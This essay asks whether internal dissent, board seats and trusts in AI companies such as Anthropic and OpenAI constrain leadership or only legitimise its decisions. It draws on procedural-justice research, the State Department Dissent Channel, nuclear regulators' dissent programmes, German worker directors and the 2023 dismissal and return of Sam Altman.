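# Internal dissent and minority rights in AI companies: do they check leadership or only legitimise it?

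## What would it take for dissenters inside an AI company to check its leadership?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the large models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, decide largely for themselves when a model is ready for the public. Much of what anyone knows about a model's dangers before its release comes from tests that the company's own staff run or commission. Some of those staff will at times think their leadership is making a serious mistake. Some companies have an official route for reporting concerns, a safety team with a part in release decisions, or a way to appeal to the board or to a trust that elects directors. These arrangements may check the people in charge, or they may do little more than make decisions look fair and agreed.

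### Who decides, and who can only object

The chief executive and other senior executives (the leadership) decide which models a company trains, what safeguards it adds and when it releases them. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the executives it supervises. Investors fund the company and usually elect the board. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and advise on safeguards. Everyone else, from engineers to sales staff, carries out the leadership's decisions.

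Real companies depart from this pattern. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing in late 2026 splits control between its founders and a trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, leaving public shareholders with a combined 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has to work through the directors it picks. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

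Employees other than the co-founders get a separate share class with votes on limited matters. Shareholder votes mostly decide who sits on the board and similar questions, and do not normally decide whether the company releases a model. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to persuade someone else to act.

That researcher belongs to an internal minority, meaning people inside a company who disagree with its leadership on a matter of substance and cannot outvote it. The minority may be a safety team, a few hundred engineers who have signed a letter, or one director on a board of seven. It need not be cautious or right. Staff who want to release a model sooner than leadership does are also an internal minority, and many of the rights that strengthen staff who are worried about a model would strengthen them too.

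Standing is a recognised right to raise objections that the company must receive and answer, even if it rejects all of them. Constraint means that leadership acts differently because of the dissenters. Legitimation means that a decision gains acceptance, inside or outside the company, because dissenters got a hearing, whether or not they changed the decision.

Legitimation becomes a problem when people give a decision credit for scrutiny that could never have changed it. Suppose a safety team asks for a month's delay and gets two hours with the chief executive, but the company releases the model on the original date. If uneasy colleagues accept the release because the safety team was heard, the meeting has legitimised the decision without constraining leadership. If the chief executive had added two weeks of testing, the meeting would have done both, and the colleagues would have had better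 reason to accept the release.

### Voice, exit and co-optation

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the basic terms for this subject in a 1970 book on how people respond when an organisation goes wrong. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and noted that the two are not mutually exclusive. At work, exit means resigning, and voice can be anything from a remark in a meeting to a petition. Voice usually takes time and effort, and sometimes ends a career. It is more effective when backed by a believable threat to leave. But people who actually leave can no longer argue from inside, and where leaving is easy, many will not bother to argue first. Hirschman thought loyalty mattered because it keeps dissatisfied people inside, and arguing, for longer.

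In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick described co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders or critics into its decision-making to avert a threat from them. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build power and navigation works in a poor region of the American South. The Authority needed peace with powerful farming interests, so it brought them into its agricultural programme. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which the newcomers share the symbols and chores of authority, from informal co-optation, in which they gain some of the power.

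Leaders can give an insider a chance to dissent without changing course. George Ball, a senior official in the US State Department, argued in the mid-1960s against escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that colleagues made Ball their resident devil's advocate. Inviting him to speak let him feel that he had done his duty and let them feel that they had listened, but the escalation continued.

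Co-optation does not always favour the organisation, though. In Selznick's case, the farming interests also shaped the Authority's policy to serve their own ends. *New Organizational Leadership*, an article on why states and international bodies bring charities and private standard-setters into their work, builds on this part of his finding to argue that co-optation can have unintended consequences and that leadership can pass from one organisation to another. Whether a critic who accepts a seat changes the organisation or is changed by it depends a good deal on what the seat allows them to do.

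### Persuasion and pressure

Dissenters can persuade leadership to change a decision by telling it something it did not know. Suppose a tester shows the chief executive that a safeguard fails whenever users write in Welsh. A chief executive who did not know this and does not want to ship a broken safeguard will have it fixed. The tester needs access to the chief executive but no leverage. This kind of persuasion does not work when leadership already knows the facts and weighs them differently.

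Dissent can also work by pressure, where ignoring it is costly. Leadership's opinion of the model stays as it was, but the dissenters could resign, refuse to do the work, or disclose what they know to a regulator or a newspaper. As a rough model, leadership yields when

p × C > V

Leadership gives way when pC is greater than V, where C is the harm the dissenters could do by leaving, refusing or disclosing, p is the chance that they do it if leadership goes ahead, and V is the value to leadership of going ahead. In an invented example, a release is worth $200m and losing a group of engineers would cost the company $1bn. If leadership puts the chance of their leaving at 10%, the expected cost is $100m and the release goes ahead. At 30%, the expected cost is $300m and leadership gives way. The tipping point is V/C, or 20%.

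Now suppose leadership gives the engineers a respectful hearing before it decides. The hearing calms them, and p falls from 30% to 15%. This lowers the expected cost of ignoring them to $150m, which is less than the release is worth, so leadership releases the model. The hearing has removed the only thing that would have stopped the release, even though nobody has lied to or punished anyone.

The same hearing might have helped the engineers by the other route. If leadership learns there of a flaw that would cost $80m in repairs and lawsuits, V drops to $120m, and even the weakened pressure is enough.

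| Invented case | p | p × C (C = $1bn) | V | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few dissenters would act | 10% | $100m | $200m | goes ahead |
| More would act | 30% | $300m | $200m | yields |
| A hearing calms them; leadership learns nothing | 15% | $150m | $200m | goes ahead |
| A hearing calms them; leadership learns of an $80m flaw | 15% | $150m | $120m | yields |

Whether a hearing strengthens or weakens dissenters thus depends on how much leadership learns from it compared with how much it calms the dissenters. But dissenters whose case is flatly refused may become angrier, and may have learned how many colleagues agree with them, in which case p goes up. Experiments on voice in other organisations give some idea of which reaction is more common.

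The model treats p as the effect of the decision, so a threat to leave counts only to the extent that giving way would reduce it. If the engineers have a 30% chance of leaving after a release and a 15% chance of leaving anyway, p is 15 percentage points. A team that was already likely to leave therefore has less influence than its anger suggests. The model also leaves out some things that matter. Leadership acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far off, and both p and C change with the dissenters' circumstances, above all how much money they have and how hard they would be to replace.

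The size of the request also matters. Going ahead today rather than two weeks later might be worth $10m, so if C is $1bn, the tipping point is 1%. Pressure is therefore likely to win delays and extra conditions far more often than cancellations. Leadership may have a long record of small concessions and still never give up anything it badly wants.

V is also a judgement, and it includes more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. NDTV Profit reports that the company warns investors this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The board therefore has legal room to put a lower value on a risky release, but it also has financial reasons to put a higher value on one. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique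 structure?* (2026), the company is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Each month of delay may be expensive for a company in that position.

### Five tests of a right to dissent

Companies describe their arrangements for dissent in very different terms, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. Can the minority block or delay? A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can keep the medicine behind the counter until the doctor rings back. A customer with the same doubt can only mention it.
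2. Does it see the facts without leadership's permission? The surveyor whom a house buyer hires goes up into the loft. A buyer who relies on the seller's photographs sees the rooms that the seller chose to photograph.
3. Is it safe from removal? Few referees would award a penalty against the home side if the home side could replace them at half-time.
4. Can it reach someone able to overrule leadership? A bank customer who gets nowhere with the branch manager may be able to go to an ombudsman, who can order the bank to pay.
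5. Is there a record outsiders can check? A hygiene rating in a restaurant's window lets passers-by compare the inspector's view with the owner's.

These questions bear on different parts of the inequality. A power to delay lets dissenters put pressure on leadership without resigning. Access to the facts mainly helps dissenters persuade, though it also makes a threat of disclosure more serious. Protection from removal raises p, because people who expect retaliation (any penalty for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings) will mostly keep quiet. A route to a higher authority replaces leadership's estimate of V with that authority's, which helps only if the authority sees the matter differently. A record raises C, because a company that shipped a faulty model looks worse if a dated memo shows it had been warned.

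Strength on one test seldom makes up for failure on another. A safety team that can delay a release but sees only the results that the product team forwards may delay the wrong releases. Protection from dismissal gives an employee little influence if they report to nobody with power. Passing every test would still show only that dissenters could check leadership, not that they do, because they may be afraid to use a veto or never think to use it.

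### Why influence is hard to see

The first difficulty is that staff who disagree may stay silent. Suppose two companies of a hundred people each receive five objections to a planned release. In one, five people disagree and all of them speak up, while in the other, fifty disagree and only one in ten does. The two companies look identical from outside, and much the same to a chief executive who goes by the number of complaints. Anonymous surveys help a little if staff believe they are anonymous.

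Concessions are also hard to interpret. Suppose a safety team objects to a release, and a week later the company postpones it by a month. The team may have persuaded the chief executive, or made him fear resignations. But the company may instead have delayed because a rival's product failed embarrassingly that week, a regulator sent a letter, or the computers needed to serve the model arrived late. Whether the team constrained leadership depends on what leadership would otherwise have done, which nobody observes directly. The company also has an incentive to credit its safety process for a delay it would have needed anyway.

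Some influence leaves no record. An executive who expects the safety team to fight a release may never propose it. Political scientists call this "anticipated reactions". It weakens the sceptic's case, because a team that has never blocked anything may be either powerless or so strong that nobody proposes what it would oppose.

Some kinds of evidence help show whether an objection changed a decision. A plan dated before the objection shows what leadership intended. Reasons written down at the time are more reliable than reasons recalled once the outcome is known. A change that cost the company money, with no outside event to explain it, is stronger evidence than one that was commercially convenient. It also helps to compare similar decisions that nobody objected to. If those were delayed by a month as well, the objection probably had little effect. Outsiders rarely get evidence this good.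 Most of what they get comes from companies, which like to publicise the times they listened to objections, and from former employees, many of whom left because nobody listened to them.

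## What happens in other organisations when dissenters get a hearing or a seat?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that give some people a hearing, refuse it to others and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real release decision. They have mostly wanted to find out what makes a procedure seem fair. Evidence about formal rights, such as an official channel to senior leaders or a seat on a board, comes from governments and ordinary companies. It is less controlled, but it comes from decisions with real stakes.

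### A hearing after the decision

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a work task and had an experimenter set the goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than students who never got to speak.

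The students who spoke after the goal was set could not have changed it. Lind and colleagues also measured how much control the students felt they had, which explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. Later experiments, in which people took part in appraising their own written work, had similar results. Participants thought the appraisal fairer when they felt that others appreciated their views, but their perceived influence made no significant difference.

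This is about as close as an experiment can get to showing that a hearing can legitimise a decision without constraining whoever makes it. The late group wasn't tricked, since the goal was plainly settled before they spoke. If that result holds at work, a company that openly admits a decision is final can still make it more acceptable by inviting comments. An innocent explanation is that people take a hearing as a sign of respect and think better of whoever offers it.

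The students had little at stake, though, and would probably never see the experimenter again. Rating a procedure as fairer is also very different from deciding not to resign. The experiment supports the idea that a hearing can lower p, the chance that dissenters act on their objection, but we can't tell from it by how much.

### When staff suspect that nobody is listening

Researchers call it pseudo-voice when a manager asks for opinions with no intention of considering them. One team looked for its effects by surveying employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation, and 137 of the 325 they approached responded. The employees rated, on seven-point scales, how much chance they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded what they said, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team.

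Employees who had more chance to influence decisions spoke up more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. Having that chance was less strongly linked to speaking up among employees who felt more ignored by their manager. Among those who rated their manager's disregard above about 2.5 out of 7, the researchers could not detect any reduction in conflict from the extra speaking up that this chance encouraged.

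The researchers concluded that pseudo-voice makes employees speak less and fight more. Their figures support the milder conclusion that a chance to speak loses its benefits when staff think nobody is listening. Few employees in the survey felt badly ignored (the average rating was 2.08), so it provides little evidence about workplaces where managers routinely ignore everyone. The survey also collected data only once, so it can't rule out that quarrels within teams make people keep quiet.

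The researchers put the same questions to the managers, and the 14 who replied rated their own disregard at 2.50, somewhat higher than their staff did. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that some employees did not notice they were being humoured. Staff contentment is therefore weak evidence that leadership listens. The researchers expected pseudo-voice to work once and then fail as employees compared what they had said with what happened, but they did not follow anyone over time to check.

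On balance, the evidence suggests that a hearing calms dissenters rather than angering them, for as long as people believe it is sincere.

### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that this works as well as real disagreement, and she and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001.

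She described the first in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and believed they were discussing by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each was reading messages that the experimenters had written in advance. They could choose among eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone began below $150,000. In some groups, all the messages favoured a low award. In others, one member argued for a high award, and participants were led to believe either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The member's arguments were identical in both cases.

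Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own, balanced between the two sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the view they already held. Hearing the devil's advocate seems to have reassured them that they had considered the other side.

The devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown in that experiment, which might have explained the difference. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with the dissenter again following a fixed script, and participants then listed as many solutions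 as they could. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions. All three devil's advocates did equally badly, even the one known to believe the assigned argument.

That believer was in much the same position as George Ball, whose colleagues called him their devil's advocate on Vietnam although he meant what he said. Being called a devil's advocate seems to weaken a dissenter's argument. Nemeth's explanation is that role-play does not show the courage it takes to argue a lonely position, and that nobody can hope to change a role-player's mind.

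Her experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than decisions. Two German experiments come a little closer to decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some agreeing at the start and others split. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member held different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all started out favouring the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

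A dissenter can therefore improve a decision without winning the argument or even being right, which makes influence harder to measure than it looks. If a safety team demands a month's delay and the argument reveals a fault that an engineer fixes in a day, the team has still constrained leadership even though it didn't get the delay.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department has given its diplomats a formal right to disagree, through its Dissent Channel, for more than half a century. *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (Gurman, 2011) traces the channel to anger over Vietnam. In 1970 a group of diplomats wrote to the Secretary of State to condemn the invasion of Cambodia. Gurman puts their number at 20, while *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer) puts it above 50. Someone leaked the letter, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle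 of the night to demand that he fire everyone who had signed. The department kept them on, and it set up the channel in 1971 and 1972.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its internal manual, opens the channel to all employees who are US citizens and promises serious, high-level review. An employee writes to the Secretary of State about a policy, and the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house advisers, handle the message. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), they have two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. The employee can ask them to widen or restrict the message's circulation. The policy stays in force while the employee waits for a reply.

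Employees have used the channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files between 1972 and 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977.

Gurman thinks the State Department's Dissent Channel mainly served the people it was supposed to challenge. In *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, her 2017 piece for The Nation, she quotes William Macomber, the official who championed it. He said he was all for the right to dissent, but "we want to keep it in the house." In November 1971 the department issued the first detailed instructions, telling staff to keep their dissent internal. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that the department did not have to act on anything it received. The channel gave diplomats an alternative to taking their objections to a newspaper, and it let senior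 officials see who objected. *The Dissent Papers*, Foreign Policy In Focus' review of Gurman's book on the subject, adds that reports which had once reached a range of officials now went straight to the Secretary, so fewer potential allies saw them.

The historian Seth Offenbach found the argument convincing when he reviewed an earlier article by Gurman, though he noted that she had not used Nixon's own archives and could not establish what part Nixon played. Some users of the channel have said much the same as Gurman. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt sent a warning about Cyprus that proved correct, but Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, ignored it. Boyatt later said that the channel helped to defuse tension over policy. He also won an award for constructive dissent and became an ambassador twice. The Nation reports that the department moved some users away from the regions they knew but dismissed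 remarkably few and promoted many.

Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, a diplomat who used to oversee the department's Dissent Channel, reject the charge that the channel has no influence. They write that messages have started policy reviews, shifted timetables and brought new people into discussions, and that some messages that failed at first shaped leaders' thinking years later. These claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them against the recent messages they rely on, which are still classified. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public messages that the channel may rarely affect policy. That sample is biased, because people have little reason to leak a message that quietly persuades the Secretary.

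Even the apparent successes are hard to attribute to dissent. Diplomats who protested against US inaction in Bosnia in 1992 get some credit for the 1995 peace agreement, but it came after three more years and a great deal of fighting. In 2013 David Holmes complained that two parts of the State Department had overlapping authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counts this as a success because Holmes' message reached the Secretary and prompted a rethink. The special office he criticised eventually closed, but under a new administration and faster than the previous one had intended.

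In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a message in the channel protesting against President Trump's order barring citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. The previous record was 51 signatures. The message reached the press, and Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that the diplomats could "either get with the program or they can go". A federal court suspended the order within days. Trump issued a narrower version in March and another in September, and the Supreme Court upheld the September version in 2018. The diplomats got part of what they wanted, but the court rulings are a better explanation for that than their message.

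In the summer of 2021 the channel worked much more as its designers intended. On 13 July about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Taliban were advancing rapidly and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The next day the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, a plan that officials said was already under way. Kabul fell on 15 August. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that year that he read what came through the channel and factored it into his actions. The staff had reached the right person a month before the collapse, but it is still hard to say what he did differently because of them.

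A House committee later demanded the Kabul message, and the department resisted for months before letting members read it with the names removed. Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* argues that this confidentiality protects the channel's users. It was written by a retired diplomat who never sent a dissent message in 40 years of service but sometimes changed policy through other bureaucratic means. Secrecy protects users from the public and Congress but not from their own superiors. Talking Points Memo's *State Dept. Officials Accused Of Retaliation Handle Internal ‘Dissent Channel’* reported that two officials accused of political retaliation against staff worked in the office that handled the messages, and Gurman told the outlet that they probably had access to the names. The department's spokeswoman said she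 had never seen the kind of political pressure alleged.

### Nuclear engineers who disagree

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion programme in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The programme goes further than the Dissent Channel because it has to settle disagreements as well as report them.

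An employee writes down what they think the agency got wrong and what the consequences could be. If the submission qualifies, a senior manager appoints a panel of three people who did not work on the disputed decision, one of them from a list that the employee supplies. The panel examines the evidence and writes a report, and the manager issues a decision with reasons. If the employee is still dissatisfied, they can appeal to the executive who runs the agency's operations. The agency publishes a short summary of the outcome, and it can release the whole file if the employee agrees.

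POGO found that processes of this type were much more likely than the State Department's to lead to identifiable changes. This may be partly because they handle different kinds of questions. Three engineers can investigate whether a pump will survive an earthquake, and an agency can admit that it got the answer wrong without abandoning its goals. Dissent at the State Department can challenge the policy itself, such as the invasion of Cambodia, and few panels could tell a president that he should not have made that decision.

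A dissenter can get a fair hearing without changing the outcome. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut down until the operator could show they would withstand newly studied earthquake faults nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck may have been wrong, and a good process will reject some objections. But his case shows that the agency's dissent programme lets engineers have a decision reviewed without giving them the power to stop anything during the review.

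POGO reports that employees rarely use most of the federal channels it studied. Many called them a waste of time and feared retaliation. Former senior officials offered a more favourable explanation, that people feel able to disagree in ordinary meetings. Surveys can help distinguish between these explanations. In a 2013 survey, only a third of employees at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things. A 2009 review of its New York branch described bank supervisors who had noticed problems before the financial crisis and kept quiet.

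A study that the nuclear regulator commissioned in 2013 found that the commitment of an agency's leaders probably mattered more to a dissent programme than any rule. This is a problem for using formal channels as a check on leadership, because they work best under leaders who welcome criticism, where staff need them least.

### Seats on boards

A seat on the board gives dissenters a vote and regular access to the people who can dismiss the chief executive. The best evidence on what this changes comes from Germany, where stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the executives. For decades, most had to reserve a third of the board's seats for employee representatives. In August 1994, a reform dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing corporations had to keep their employee representatives.

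In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with corporations founded shortly after it. Two corporations founded a few months apart on either side of the cut-off should be much alike except for the rule, whereas companies with and without worker directors generally differ in size, age and industry. To check that they were not just measuring the effect of a slight difference in age, they ran the same comparison on limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

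Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on labour's share of income, and no clear effect on profits. Corporations with worker directors outsourced less of their work and held more capital, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less for fear that workers on the board would claim the returns.

The vote counts on boards help explain why worker directors had no effect on pay. On a board of six, two worker directors lose four to two whenever the other directors vote together against them. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. Many German companies also already had works councils and union agreements, so the seats may have added little to workers' influence.

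The effect on investment is more interesting, because a minority that loses every vote would not be expected to produce it. Jäger and colleagues suggest that regular contact in the boardroom lets the two sides share information and bargain over investment. If so, worker directors have very little influence through votes but some through persuasion when both sides can gain.

Directors of any kind seldom vote against management. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of the issues they discussed. Executives may have avoided some disagreements by dropping proposals they expected the board to dislike. But management presented only one option on 99% of the issues, which gave directors little choice. The boards asked for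 more information on 8%.

Listed companies in China have to disclose how independent directors voted, so researchers can track what happens to those who dissent. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied these votes from 2004 to 2012. Directors who dissented eventually gained more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of penalties from regulators. Their dissent improved the companies mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of it and reacted. If nobody outside the boardroom heard about a dissenting vote, it would lose most of that effect and the dissenter would get no credit for it. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016), also using Chinese data, found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left.

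The five tests give these arrangements quite different profiles.

| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel | No | Only what the job provides | Rules forbid reprisals; many fear them | Secretary of State | Mostly secret for decades |
| Differing Professional Opinion | No | Panel examines the evidence | Rules forbid reprisals; some fear them | Senior manager, then head of operations | Summary; full file if the author agrees |
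| German worker directors (one third of seats) | No | Board papers | Staff elect them | They sit on the body that appoints executives | Confidential |
| Chinese independent directors | Only with a majority | Board papers | Weak, since large shareholders can replace them | Regulators and investors, through disclosure | Votes and reasons |

None of these arrangements lets a minority stop a decision on its own, so their modest results are weak evidence about what a real power to delay decisions would achieve.

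### What carries over to AI companies

The findings about how people react to a hearing should transfer best to AI companies, because they concern ordinary habits of mind and the Dutch survey found reactions in a real workplace similar to those in the laboratory. Pseudo-voice may even be harder to sustain at a company that releases several models a year, because its safety staff can repeatedly compare their advice with what happened. New staff have no such history, however, and a fast-growing company has many of them.

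The State Department's timetable for answering dissenters would be too slow for decisions about releasing AI models. It allows up to 60 working days, or 12 weeks, for a reply. A tester who objected two weeks before a release could get the reply as late as ten weeks after it, and would be in much the same position as Lind's students who spoke after the experimenter had set the goal. A dissent channel for release decisions needs either much faster replies or a rule that the release waits for the reply.

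The nuclear regulator's panels seem a good model for technical disputes inside an AI company, but a poor one for disputes about how much risk to accept. Three engineers who did not build a safeguard can find out whether it fails when users write in Welsh, but they have no special ability to decide how much risk of a cyberattack is worth accepting to beat a competitor to market. The regulator also has no product to sell, so admitting a mistake is embarrassing for it, whereas an AI company that admits one might lose a quarter's revenue.

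Nemeth's research on devil's advocates, which suggests that people discount criticism somebody was assigned to make, applies less closely to the red teams that AI companies employ to attack a model and find its weaknesses. Her devil's advocates had only arguments, whereas a red team that gets a model to write working attack code has a demonstration, which is just as convincing whoever asked for it. Her results apply more closely to a colleague whom the chief executive asks, at the final meeting, to argue against release.

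Electing worker directors might not give safety dissenters a voice on an AI company's board. This problem seldom arises in German factories, where employees elect these directors to look after employees, and most employees want secure jobs and better pay. Staff who think a model is dangerous worry mainly about people outside the company, and their colleagues may well disagree with them. In an election among all staff, the safety team could lose to candidates who want to release models sooner.

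## Can a board or trust overrule an AI company's chief executive?

Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest formal power a company's board has. OpenAI's board used it in November 2023, when four directors removed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Anthropic has completed a different structure, in which a trust picks most of the directors.

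### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the charity's board kept control. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped design this arrangement. Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn, had no vote on the board.

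In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president and board chair Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

Much of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

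The directors had full authority over Altman but depended on him for much of what they knew. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner, who has no such ties, has also said that the board was not told in advance and that she learned of the release on Twitter. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reported that other former directors complained in court of Altman's lack of candour and resistance to oversight.

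The case for dismissing Altman came from two of his senior colleagues. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had spent months gathering evidence. In an earlier deposition, he described sending the three outside directors a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had waited to act until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

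Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. He once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman told the court he believed he was trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them.

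On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted Altman out. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company the same day.

Employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86bn, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take him back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

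On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The directors backed down late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but without a seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair.

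Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the OpenAI board's motive for dismissing its chief executive. WilmerHale concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached that conclusion. The two explanations also overlap, since a board that can't believe its chief executive can't oversee safety. But the episode is better evidence about whether a board can make a dismissal last than about what happens when a board objects to a particular model.

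### Why the directors lost

Neither investors nor employees outside the board had a vote on who ran OpenAI, and WilmerHale agreed that the directors had acted within their powers. But the company's value lay mostly in people who could leave. The inequality p × C > V applies here with the roles reversed, because the directors were making the decision and the staff were threatening to leave over it. More than nine in ten employees had joined the threat, so p looked high, and C was close to the value of the whole company.

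Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable by offering to hire all of them. Staff who resign in protest normally have to find new jobs one at a time, with no guarantee that their colleagues will follow. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could probably have resumed much of the same work there. The share sale also gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, although nobody can tell how many signed for the money and how many out of loyalty or alarm.

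The threat also reduced V, the value to the directors of holding firm. They wanted to stop a man they distrusted from running a leading AI laboratory. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have run much the same laboratory inside a company whose board had no charitable mission. The directors would still have legally controlled OpenAI, but they would have lost nearly everything that control was meant to oversee.

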